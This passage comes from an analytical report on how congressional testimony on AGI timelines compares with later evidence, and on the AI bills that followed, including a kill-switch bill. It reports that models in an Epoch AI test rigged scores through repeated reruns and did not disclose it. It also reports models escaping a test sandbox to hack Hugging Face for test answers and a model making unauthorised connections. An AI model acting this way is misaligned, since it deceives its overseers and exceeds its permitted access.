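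On the evidence, Amodei was right that the risk would become serious enough for developers to act on within about two years. The alarming part of his forecast was that AI could supply every missing step, and nobody has shown this publicly. He deserves credit for extrapolating from much weaker models, and if anything, he was cautious about the trend. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index of many benchmarks rose almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two, with the change coming in April 2024.

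### What current models can do

Whether AGI looks close in December 2026 depends heavily on the definition, because AI now does some things better than nearly any person and remains poor at others.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimates the length of software task a model can complete half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. *Automating AI Research* (2026), published in Clark's newsletter, Import AI, collects the results. The best models managed tasks of about 30 seconds in 2022 and four minutes in 2023. OpenAI's o1, the model that had impressed Saunders, managed 40 minutes, and a Claude model reached about 12 hours in 2026. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* adds that Claude Mythos Preview, a newer model, could handle tasks of at least 16 hours, about the longest METR could measure with the tasks it had.

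These results are mainly relevant to OpenAI's charter definition, which Saunders used, because it requires systems that work on their own. A working month is about 160 hours, ten times the length of task Mythos Preview could complete. In METR's earlier trend, task length doubled every four months, so a tenfold increase (about 3.3 doublings) would take about 13 months. If that trend holds, a model could do a month of software work around the middle of 2027, shortly before Saunders's three years are up. But this assumes a 50% success rate, which is too low for an employer to leave a month of work unsupervised, and software is only a small part of the "economically valuable work" in the charter.

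Progress in mathematics is more relevant to Toner's 2024 definition, AI "roughly as smart as a human", and to the "geniuses" in Anthropic's phrase. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open question about which problems computers can solve even approximately. Scott Aaronson's post *The Mathocalypse*, from the same month, reports that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, thought the proof introduced a completely new construction. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with AI, followed in November. Schmidt had predicted the equivalent of top graduate students by April 2026. He may have been off by a few months, but the AI that arrived was much better than he had described. These proofs do not show that the same systems could run a hospital ward or a sales team.

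Automated AI research provides the most important evidence for what comes next. According to a Reuters report on KSL, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from 1% in March, and collaborated with people on more than 90% of it. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) defines leading as making the more consequential decisions, such as which direction the research takes. Claude was not fully autonomous in any part of the work. Anthropic used its own models to rate who was leading, so the trend is probably more reliable than the exact share.

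*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI that had much weaker results. Epoch AI asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a better way of training AI, and gave each 3,000 hours on specialized chips. It compared their methods with a recent human invention, unknown to both models, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it also made training slower. Correcting for the slowdown and for a trick described below reduced the figure to 15%. Fable 5 failed to improve performance.

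Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a good score. Both had noted in their recorded reasoning that this would inflate the results, but neither write-up disclosed it properly. People would therefore have to check such work closely, which removes much of the saving. Newer models that had probably seen the human paper in training did better but still could not fully match it, so evidently the models lacked more than ideas.

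This is one task compared with one human paper, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both released stronger models since. But other evidence supports the same conclusion. In the two case studies behind *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, agents handled all the engineering on unpublished research questions, but the original researchers rejected both results. METR's latest tests, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), showed fast progress that is also getting harder to measure. METR had asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

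The likely reason is that developers train these systems with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. This works well when a computer can check the answer, as with code and formal proofs, but it is harder to use when success is vague or takes months to appear. Some of the "significant gaps" that Saunders left unexplained in 2024 may have been in tasks of this kind.

Whether AGI has arrived depends on the definition, and Russell and Altman gave different ones in testimony less than two years apart. Russell's definition requires machines to match people "in every relevant dimension", so one important failure is enough to rule it out, and AGI has clearly not arrived by that standard. Altman's 2025 statement defines it as a system that tackles complex problems "at human level, in many fields", and there is a good case that such a system exists.

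### Clark's date arrives

Clark gave Congress no clear test for powerful AI. Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* had described it more specifically, as a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, able to work alone on tasks that take days or weeks, and running as millions of copies.

AI systems probably already meet the Nobel standard in mathematics, and they are well on the way to the required independence on long software tasks. The number of copies is hard to judge from outside. KSL's report gives about 30,000 agents working at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform in August, but customers were running many more. The systems still lack the breadth expected of a Nobel-level scientist, which includes the ability to design useful experiments.

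Even people with very short timelines expect Clark's system slightly later than he did. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), including the former OpenAI researcher Kokotajlo, give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028, so their chance for March 2027 must be lower. They also expect AI to become good enough in 2027 to replace a company's entire human research staff.

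Their estimates assume that nobody deliberately slows development, so a deliberate slowdown could make Clark's forecast impossible to score. In September 2026, Amodei called for the leading developers to coordinate on a slower pace. If they do and no powerful AI appears by spring, the outcome will count against what Clark told LaHood but not against his more cautious opening statement.

On present evidence, Clark's forecast appears too early, probably by months rather than decades. Although small by forecasting standards, that would be a large error for a legislator who had planned around the date.

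### What a 10% forecast can and cannot show

Saunders's three-year forecast of "at least a 10% chance" of something catastrophically dangerous has two to nine months left, depending on whether the period began when he resigned or when he testified. Either outcome will probably be weak evidence of how good his judgment was.

Suppose a senator in September 2024 thought Saunders and a second expert were equally likely to be right. Saunders put the chance of something catastrophically dangerous appearing at 10%, and the other expert put it at 1%. If nothing of that kind appears, the senator should multiply the odds on Saunders by 0.90/0.99, or about 0.91, because Saunders gave that outcome a 90% chance and the other expert gave it 99%. The senator's confidence in Saunders would then fall from 50% to about 48%, which would change few votes.

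If such a system does appear, the ratio is 0.10/0.01, so the odds shift tenfold in Saunders's favor and confidence in him rises from 50% to about 91%. A forecast period that ends without such a system shifts the odds much less. It would take about 24 separate forecasts like this one, all ending that way, to shift the odds tenfold against him. At three years each, the senator would wait more than seventy years.

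The words "at least" make the forecast even harder to test, because Saunders did not say how far above 10% he would go. Someone who privately put the chance at 50% could have said the same thing. If the predicted event did not happen, that would roughly halve the odds that this person was right rather than the expert who put the chance at 1%.

Saunders's forecast is also hard to score because it was about a dangerous system, and a system can be dangerous for some time before anything terrible happens. The closest thing to an outside assessment is METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's July 2026 models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. The review covers only the risks of automated research at one company.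 A low risk in July 2026 is compatible with a 2024 estimate of either 10% or 1%, so the senator would still have to judge Saunders by his reasons.

### Whether insiders exaggerate for money

The suspicion that talk of AGI is good for business has become more plausible since Hawley raised it. Anthropic went public in the fall of 2026, soon after it announced that Claude led a quarter of its research. Investors may well pay more for a company if its AI is becoming able to develop better AI.

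Several of the people with the shortest timelines gave up money to speak, which is often cited in defense of their forecasts. Kokotajlo risked his equity when he refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, and he could not have known that the company would back down. Saunders gave up his job. These sacrifices are good evidence that the two men meant what they said, but not that they were right, since people also give up money for mistaken beliefs.

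Kokotajlo now makes forecasts for a living, which gives him a reputation to protect, but his group's record does not look much like salesmanship. Its best-known scenario had AI taking over AI research in 2027. By August 2026 Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, gave only even odds that AI could replace a company's researchers before 2029, an estimate that someone who only wanted to alarm people would be unlikely to publish. In November he and his coauthors returned to 2027 as the date.

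The executives' case is less clear. Anthropic has argued that the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier AI, as The Decoder reported, and a real pause would cost the company a great deal of revenue. But calling for a joint slowdown costs it little revenue until everyone agrees, and the slowdown itself would keep the leading companies ahead. A company that makes such a call also signals to customers that its product is powerful. Outsiders cannot tell how much of this Amodei had in mind.

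METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report in May and concluded that the company had not adequately supported its case. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used models. METR thought the survey was weak evidence because of its small sample and its framing, and because people answer such questions badly. This suggests caution about insiders' impressions of their own progress. But METR also objected that the argument neglected how much AI might speed up research before fully automating it, which made the company too reassuring on that point.

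METR then got much closer access. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration. An outside group with no equity at stake had therefore broadly supported what insiders had been saying. The public still has to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic promises to let evaluators from several organizations work inside the company, which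 would help if they can publish what they see.

If insiders routinely exaggerated for profit, their forecasts should keep turning out too early. The one-year end of Toner's range was too early, and Clark's date probably will be, but Amodei's and Schmidt's forecasts were not. Four forecasts are too few to rule out that any of these insiders exaggerated, but they don't look routinely exaggerated.

Independence from the companies does not guarantee accuracy either. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, Bengio said in July 2023 that academics were a good yardstick because many have no commercial ties and all have a reputation to protect. Bengio and Marcus both fit that description, yet they disagreed by decades about when AGI would arrive.

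### The skeptics' record

Marcus's fifty-year forecast runs to 2073, but taken at face value, it looks much too long. The best systems could do only a few minutes of software work in 2023 and can now do days of it. Unreliability, one of the weaknesses he pointed to that year, is still a serious problem, though, as the padded results in Epoch AI's test show.

Marcus and Bengio were arguably right that the systems of 2023 lacked something basic. Epoch AI links the acceleration of 2024 to reasoning models and heavier use of reinforcement learning, which involve more than making the same models bigger. But o1, a reasoning model, appeared only sixteen months after Marcus testified.

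Marcus estimated that self-improving machines could be two years away or twenty. The share of Anthropic's research that Claude does suggests that the process has at least begun, well inside that range. A range that wide was unlikely to be wrong, so Marcus deserves no more credit for it than Saunders does for calling his timeline "plausible".

Mitchell made no forecast, but her objection to the word "general" has held up well, because a system that can prove a famous conjecture but cannot design a useful test is very hard to place on a single scale up to "human". Her suggestion that researchers could foresee dangerous behavior by studying the training data has held up less well, since the Unique Games proof is strong evidence that a model can produce something completely new.

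Mahnken's refusal to predict has some support, because the forecasters who study AI progress most closely were badly wrong over three months. In August 2026, even the most aggressive version of the model used by Lifland and colleagues gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress as much by November as METR's findings imply. But the forecasters had expected slower progress, and that error does not support Mahnken's advice that the committee worry more about excessive caution.

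## Bills on advanced AI that followed the hearings

Members of Congress proposed four main measures on advanced AI after the hearings, and only one has become law. It orders the Pentagon to try to predict how AI will develop, which Mahnken had told a House committee in June 2025 was difficult, if not impossible. Congress passed it six months after his testimony, and it places no duties on AI companies. A Senate bill on compulsory testing and a House bill on emergency shutdowns would impose duties, but neither has left committee as far as public trackers show. The fourth measure, an AGI Safety Act, may never have got beyond an announcement.

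### A Pentagon committee on AGI

Senator Rounds and three colleagues wrote the 2024 roadmap that encouraged committees to define AGI and assess how likely it was. On July 31, 2025, he introduced a bill that took up both tasks. U.S. Congress' *S. 2604* (2025) defined AGI as AI with the potential to "match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks" and would require the Secretary of Defense to set up a steering committee to study it. AIP's *A bill to require the Secretary of Defense to establish the Artificial* (2025) lists one Democratic cosponsor and no action after the day Rounds introduced it.

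The idea survived because House and Senate negotiators put a revised version into the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, according to DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025). The act became law on December 18, 2025. The provision, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), gave the Pentagon until April 1, 2026, to create the committee. The deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead it together, and the other members include the second-ranking officers of the armed services and the Pentagon's chief AI officer.

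Among other things, the committee must analyze, over several time horizons, the "forecasted trajectory" of technologies that could lead to AGI, so Congress has in effect asked the Pentagon for its own AGI timeline. The committee must also assess whether adversaries are pursuing AGI, plan defenses against it, and work out how people could override advanced AI in military use. It must meet at least every three months and report to the defense committees of Congress, with a public version, by January 31, 2027, which is within the period when Clark thought powerful AI could be built. The committee expires at the end of 2027.

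The bill's negotiators took AGI out of the committee's name, dropped Rounds's definition of the term, and widened the subject to any AI more advanced than existing systems, "including" systems that approach or achieve AGI. The committee can therefore do useful work even if AGI is decades away or its members can't agree on what the term means. But unless the committee defines AGI, nobody will be able to compare its forecast with Clark's or Saunders's.

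It is unclear whether the committee has ever met. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) report in *The NDAA* that as of June 30, 2026, three months after the deadline, there was no public sign that the Pentagon had created it. They note that this is not necessarily a cause for concern, since the law does not require the Pentagon to announce the committee or its meetings. They worry more that Congress gave it no staff or budget of its own. If it met only as often as the law requires, it would have three or four meetings before the report, and its senior members might hand the work to subordinates who have less power to settle disagreements.

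In March 2026 Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, pressed the Pentagon on the subject, asking for a staff briefing within 60 days and suggesting questions for the committee to study. In his letter, published in his office's *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy* (2026), he asked whether AI could become so good at AI research that one country gains a lasting lead, how the United States would know if China was close to this, and how to detect AI development in secret data centers. Banks addressed the objection that AGI is speculative by writing that nobody knows whether progress will be fast or slow and that the Pentagon should prepare for both.

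In November 2026 the Pentagon renamed the office of its chief AI officer the Super Intelligence Office. According to the announcement, carried by Soldier Systems' *Near Earth Autonomy Demonstrates Hazard Avoidance and Adaptive Mission Execution* (2026), the change came after the president directed the government to replace the term "artificial intelligence", and existing programs continue unchanged. The new name is therefore not evidence that the Pentagon has reached a view about AI far more capable than people.

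The committee may be only a first step. In June, the House Rules Committee (2026) published an amendment to the House's next defense bill that would make preparing for AGI a standing duty of the same AI officer. That year's defense bill had not passed by mid-November.

### A test that nobody can fail

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act on September 29, 2025, two years after they published their framework for licensing AI developers. The bill is much less demanding than the framework because it would require companies to submit to federal testing without requiring them to pass.

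The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* would apply to any system that took more than 10^26 (a hundred trillion trillion) calculations to train. The Department of Energy would have 90 days to start a testing program. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over a system's code, training data and weights. Anyone who released a system without complying would pay at least $1 million a day.

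The department would run classified tests in which experts try to break each system's safeguards. It would look for signs that people could lose control of the system, that a foreign adversary could turn it into a weapon, or that it deceives its operators. It would also consider threats to infrastructure and serious harm to civil liberties, competition and jobs. The developer would then get a formal report on the risks. But the ban on release applies only to developers who refuse to take part or to provide information, so a developer could do badly on every test and still release the system.

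In 2023 Altman and Amodei had both asked for tests that a model must pass. The bill's sponsors chose to collect evidence first. The bill gives the department 360 days to recommend a permanent system of oversight, which could include licenses. The department would update the plan every year until the program ended after seven years, unless Congress renewed it. This approach makes sense if there is time to learn, but Clark's timeline did not leave enough. Even if the bill had passed on the day the senators introduced it, the first recommendations could have arrived as late as September 2026.

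The bill also requires the department to prepare options, "including potential nationalization", in case superintelligence seems likely. The bill's definition of superintelligence is easier to meet than the usual one because it does not require a system to be smarter than a person. A system qualifies if it can work alone for long periods, can "match or exceed" people at most tasks, and might be able to change itself in ways that escape human control. Most of the witnesses would have called such a system AGI.

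The fixed threshold is a weakness. Amodei told the same subcommittee in 2023 that algorithms were becoming about twice as efficient each year. At that rate, a model that needed 10^26 calculations in 2025 would need only a quarter as many in 2027 and would fall outside the law. The energy secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution.

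Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) made a different complaint, arguing that compulsory disclosure backed by fines amounts to regulation in practice and would certainly grow into more. It also pointed out that the bill provides no new money. The first point is partly right, since companies could not legally release a large model without the department's involvement, but the department could not tell them to change it. The lack of money seems more serious. The department would have to hire people able to test the world's most advanced models within 90 days, and the bill only invites it to say later whether it needs more funding.

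Hawley answered the charge of overregulation by calling the bill "common-sense testing and oversight" that would inform Congress and the public, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department would host AI risk program under Senate bill*. Blumenthal said companies had rushed unsafe products to market with little testing. Both senators were arguing against the Trump administration's direction. Two months earlier, its AI Action Plan had prioritized removing barriers to development over safety rules.

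Villasenor warned in May 2025 that a government database would attract spies. That risk is greater under this bill, because the department could hold the model weights themselves. The bill makes the tests classified but sets no security standard for the material that companies hand over.

The Senate referred the bill to the Commerce Committee, whose chairman, Cruz, had held the May 2025 hearing on removing regulatory barriers. In June 2026, LegisLetter's *S. 2938* still listed that referral as the latest action.

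### Krishnamoorthi's AGI Safety Act

Krishnamoorthi told the June 2025 hearing that his planned AGI Safety Act would set two requirements for AGI. According to MeriTalk, such systems would have to share human values and obey the same laws as people. It is unclear whether he ever introduced it. Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), current to February, does not include it among bills that restrict developers, but this is weak evidence that he did not, because the tracker is selective and also omits Hawley and Blumenthal's bill from that list.

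No text of the act was published, so it is not known who would have enforced it or what the penalties would have been. The act would presumably have applied once a system counted as AGI, so an agency would have needed a test for that. The text would also have had to settle how to apply the two requirements Krishnamoorthi described, since people disagree about values and the law punishes people in ways that do not work on software. He probably meant to hold the developer responsible, in which case the second requirement is close to the liability rules that Harris and Toner wanted in 2024.

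Krishnamoorthi had more success with the No Adversarial AI Act, a bill about China that he and Moolenaar introduced on the day of the hearing. It would stop federal agencies from using AI from companies such as DeepSeek without special approval. Steptoe listed the bill as introduced but not passed. However, the fiscal 2026 defense act bans certain foreign AI products, including DeepSeek's, according to Basumallik and colleagues.

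### The AI Kill Switch Act

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face. The models had been looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test they were taking. Two days later, Representatives Lieu and Moran introduced a bill that would let the government order a company to shut down a dangerous AI system. Moran, a Texas Republican, had asked Clark and Beall in 2025 about AI that does its own research.

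The incident helps explain the attention the bill received, but the sponsors had probably written most of the bill before they knew of the incident. The copy on Lieu's website, U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), carries a drafting stamp of July 13, eight days before OpenAI's disclosure. The sponsors also had an earlier reason to write it. In June the Commerce Department had imposed export controls on Anthropic's two most advanced models, after a report that Amazon researchers had found a way around the safeguards of one of them. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) explains that the order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic cut everyone off because it could not check its users' nationality.

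The bill covers systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, if the company offers them to others and earned at least $500 million from them the year before. The company would have to be able to stop the system from running, cut off users and shut the system down completely. It would have 15 days to report a serious incident to the Department of Homeland Security. The department's cybersecurity agency would write the detailed rules.

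Four kinds of incident would allow the department to step in:

- a system interferes with a lawful order to shut it down
- it hides its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- it does something its developer did not intend, and at least 10 people die or the damage reaches $100 million
- it pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario

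After consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, the homeland security secretary could order a response in proportion to the incident, from restricting some users to a full shutdown. Defying an order could cost a company up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million a day.

The bill might not have covered the incident that made it famous, in which OpenAI's models escaped during a test. It excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". It also covers only systems that a company makes available to others, and one of the models was unreleased. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) pointed out both problems. The department could argue that the test had ended once the models entered another company's systems, since red-teaming under the bill takes place in a controlled environment.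 But the bill does not define "other structured testing", and OpenAI could reply that its evaluation was still running. The department could use its rules to widen the list of covered systems, but the bill gives it no similar power over the list of incidents.

An AI system may be most dangerous before release, when its developer knows least about it. The sponsors' press release, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), mentions the OpenAI incident but promises action when a "deployed" model goes rogue.

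A switch would also be of limited use once a model's weights have been downloaded or stolen, because the developer can turn off only the copies on its own computers. Companies can already shut down models they host themselves, as Anthropic showed in June, so the bill's main addition would be a legal procedure for ordering a shutdown.

Lieu made that procedure the center of his case. In an August op-ed, *AI is already too powerful*, Lieu (2026) acknowledged that some people would say the government already had the tools it needed. He answered that in June Washington had to improvise with a trade law that was not designed for AI emergencies and left no options between doing nothing and a shutdown felt around the world.

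Conservative critics worried about the government's power. *Skynet Panic or Power Grab* (Charles, 2026) warned in its headline that officials could shut down AI "on a whim". That is an exaggeration, since an incident must already have occurred and the company could go to a federal appeals court. But some of the triggers are broad. AI models quite often do small things that their developers did not intend, and on a literal reading that could count as loss of control. An appeal also would not suspend the order. The company could ask the department within 48 hours to reconsider, but an answer could take up to five days, and no answer would count as a refusal.

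A sudden shutdown would also cause problems for businesses that rely on the model, a concern raised in TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026). To address this, the bill would have the department consider moving customers to a backup or an earlier version and weigh the risk to critical infrastructure. Foreign governments may be harder to reassure. The day before the sponsors introduced the bill, Reuters reported that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had told American diplomats to push back on talk of a "kill switch" on US technology, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026).

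The Trump administration has argued more generally that heavy restrictions could hurt American competitiveness. The sponsors replied that control makes speed possible. Lieu wrote that brakes "are what let cars go fast", and Beall, whose group endorsed the bill, said much the same. Clark made a similar argument about airbags in 2025. Both arguments are more convincing when applied to competition for customers than to a race to superintelligence.

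By late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended. House Democrats, who take control of the chamber in January, had just elected him caucus chair.

### What the witnesses asked for and what they got

Witnesses at the hearings made many more requests than these four measures cover. The table lists the main requests and what had happened on each by December 2026.

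| Request | Who made it | Result | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests before release | Altman and Amodei, 2023 | Risk Evaluation Act, without a pass mark; companies share models with the government voluntarily | Bill |
| Licenses for developers | Altman, Marcus and Bourgon, 2023 | Risk Evaluation Act would only have the Energy Department consider them | Vanished as a direct proposal |
| Withdrawal of systems that break into other computers | Russell, 2023 | AI Kill Switch Act, with an exception for tests | Bill |
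| Independent audits | Altman, 2023; Toner, 2024 | Two California laws | State law |
| Public disclosure of tests and incidents | Toner, 2024 | Federal proposals; California requires large developers to publish safety frameworks | Partly state law |
| Whistleblower protection | Saunders and Toner, 2024 | AI Whistleblower Protection Act; narrower protection in California | Bill, partly state law |
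| Clear liability | Toner and Harris, 2024 | AI LEAD Act, from Durbin and Hawley | Bill |
| More federal expertise | Toner, 2024 | Pentagon steering committee; a separate bill on hiring | Partly law |
| Security against theft | Saunders, 2024; Toner, 2025 | Rules for Pentagon contractors | Partly law |
| No smarter-than-human AI until it is safe | Bourgon, 2023 | Senator Bernie Sanders was reportedly planning a ban in September 2026 | No law |

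The federal provisions that became law all passed as part of the defense act, and they mostly bind the Pentagon and its suppliers. Section 1513 of the fiscal 2026 act requires the Pentagon to write security standards for companies that develop or host AI for it. The standards must cover insider threats, the danger Saunders had described at OpenAI, but they don't apply to developers without a Pentagon contract. The Pentagon must also weigh security against the drawbacks of slowing AI down, and Basumallik and colleagues expect it to favor speed. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who runs the department, wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

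Section 1533 requires a standard method for assessing the AI models that the Pentagon uses. The method is due by June 2027, and the Pentagon must apply it to its major systems by January 2028. The definition of a major system excludes those with fewer than 500 users and those still in research, which may include the most powerful ones. Clark wanted national security tests ready before powerful AI arrived, but these will probably be late even if powerful AI arrives a year later than he forecast.

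Creating a committee is also easier than finding people who understand the subject. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the office overseeing the military's responsible use of AI since 2022 had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026. Toner had asked for faster hiring of technical experts. The AI Talent Act, which would let agencies set up AI hiring teams, had not advanced beyond introduction when Steptoe updated its tracker that month.

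California went further than Congress on audits. In 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws, one under which the state will choose independent organizations to assess the risks of new frontier models, and another that creates a register of AI auditors. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) gives deadlines of January 2028 and January 2029. The laws partly meet Toner's proposal for licensed auditors, but their deadlines fall after the earliest dates that insiders gave for AGI.

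Congress might still override these state laws. The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan developed from their earlier draft, would bar states from adding new duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November Trahan published an outline that would instead replace only the weaker state laws, but no bill text had followed by the end of the month. Lieu has said he would reject a federal standard that stopped states from going further.

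The White House has meanwhile preferred agreements to laws. In September 2026 it announced an executive order and an accord with AI companies, and the vice president praised working with the companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Six leading developers joined the accord, and the government may let the industry set up a body to write the industry's own safety and security standards (Daws, 2026, *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*). Such a body would fall short of what Toner and Saunders wanted, because both had told senators that companies should not be left to judge their own safety work.

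Klobuchar, Cruz and Majority Leader John Thune were also negotiating an AI safety bill in September, and LaCasse reported that they might introduce it within days. The negotiations had not produced a law by early December. All the pending bills expire when this Congress ends in January. Lieu is already drafting another bill, which covers testing, auditing and disclosure.

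## Whether the testimony changed security-minded legislators

A bill that follows a hearing is weak evidence that the hearing changed anyone's mind. Blumenthal and Hawley wanted to license AI developers before any former employee testified, and a member who has just read about AI models breaking into a company's systems does not need an old forecast to want an off switch. Before crediting the testimony with changing a legislator, one would want to see four things:

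- The legislator spoke differently about advanced AI beforehand.
- The legislator credits the testimony.
- The legislator acted on it at some cost, such as a fight with party leaders.
- No other event explains the timing better.

This test is strict, because politicians rarely say that a witness persuaded them, and supporting a popular bill carries little political risk even for a legislator who has really changed their mind. A legislator who fails it may still have learned something from the witnesses. But almost anyone who mentioned AGI after September 2024 would pass a looser test.

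None of the legislators below clearly passes all four parts. Moran, the Texas Republican who co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act, comes closest.

| Legislator | Different view before? | Credits the testimony? | Cost of acting | What else could explain the timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal | Hardly | Yes | None obvious | He had warned of superhuman AI since 2023 |
| Hawley | No | Partly | Some, within his own party | His fear of corporate power |
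| Rounds, Heinrich and Young | No | Not clearly | Little | The 2023 forums, then cyberattacks |
| Warner | Partly | Credits insiders, but for warnings in 2026 | Little | The incidents of 2026 |
| Krishnamoorthi | Unknown | No, he acted first | None obvious | DeepSeek, press reports and a private meeting |
| Moran | Partly | Thanked the witnesses for informing him | Some | The shutdown and the hack of 2026 |
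| Tokuda | Unknown | Yes, Beall's | None obvious | Unknown |
| Torres | Unknown | No | None obvious | Rivalry with China |

### Blumenthal and Hawley

Blumenthal had little room to change. In July 2023 he told three witnesses that superhuman AI was perhaps a couple of years away, and he and Hawley published their licensing framework that September, a year before Saunders and Toner testified. *Senate Judiciary Subcommittee Hosts Hearing on Oversight of AI* (Hendrix, 2024) reports that Blumenthal opened the 2024 hearing by saying he hoped it would give his colleagues the urgency he already felt. He called the witnesses "enormously enlightening", so he easily passes the second part of the test, but he seems to have valued them mainly as a way to persuade other people.

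What did change was how much the two senators would put in writing. Their 2023 framework did not mention AGI, while their 2025 bill would have officials plan for superintelligence. Toner and Saunders testified between the two, and may have made the subject respectable enough for a bill. A great deal else happened in those two years, though. The bill also demands less of companies than the framework did, which would be odd if the testimony had alarmed the senators. (They may simply have asked for what they thought a Republican Senate might accept.)

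Hawley took a political risk in June 2025, when he, Blackburn and Senator Rand Paul of Kentucky reportedly asked their own party's leader to drop the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, Transformer noted. They wrote on the day Clark testified to the House, so the date Clark forecast is unlikely to have been their reason.

In September 2026 President Trump called the alarm about AI a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Hawley kept promoting his testing bill, which put him at odds with a president of his own party, but he disagreed politely. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reports that he praised the administration for doing some of this work informally and asked for "a little more process around it". His nightmare in 2023 was that two or three corporations would control AI, which would give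 him a reason to regulate them even if AGI were fifty years away.

### The hosts of the Senate forums

Rounds, Heinrich and Young also encountered the subject in 2023. At one of the closed Senate forums that fall, Max Tegmark, the physicist who organized the letter calling for a pause in AI development, tried to bring up superintelligence, which he thought could arrive within three years. Another speaker recommended not discussing it, according to the Washington Examiner's *Organizer of AI ‘pause’ letter warns Congress is not moving fast enough*.

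By December 2023, the senators hosting the AI Insight Forums had devoted a whole forum to doomsday scenarios. Bourgon wrote to them that AI could cause human extinction, and Omaar (2023), in *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum*, traced most such scenarios to fears of "God-like AI". These senators were therefore already willing to discuss the subject nine months before Saunders and Toner testified.

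Rounds introduced his bill for a Pentagon committee on AGI five weeks after Clark's testimony, but the bill took up tasks from the roadmap he had helped write in May 2024, so the testimony may not have prompted it.

Rounds has since found more immediate reasons for urgency. He chairs the Armed Services subcommittee on cybersecurity, and in November 2026 he and Cantwell wrote to the head of the White House's task force on "super intelligence", as the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach* explains. In the letter, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2026) published, they cited four recent developments:

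- AI had found serious, decades-old flaws in PHP, software that runs millions of websites.
- Unauthorized AI agents had got into customers' accounts at major American banks.
- A wave of cyberattacks had hit companies and financial institutions in Japan.
- A Chinese model had tried to connect to a server in China without permission during a security test.

All four had already happened, so a senator could find them alarming without any view about when AGI will arrive.

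Young made a similar case that September, warning of AI-enabled attacks on hospitals and electric grids and asking Rubio to arrange formal talks between the National Security Council and AI developers (Gold, 2026, *Republican presses White House for more AI oversight*). He evidently thinks insiders know things the government needs to hear. But he was asking for new conversations, and the threats he named involved hacking, so his request doesn't show that earlier testimony on AGI timelines changed his views.

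There is less evidence about Heinrich. The clearest signs of his interest in AGI are the forums and the roadmap, and both came before the former employees testified.

### Warner and the companies' own warnings

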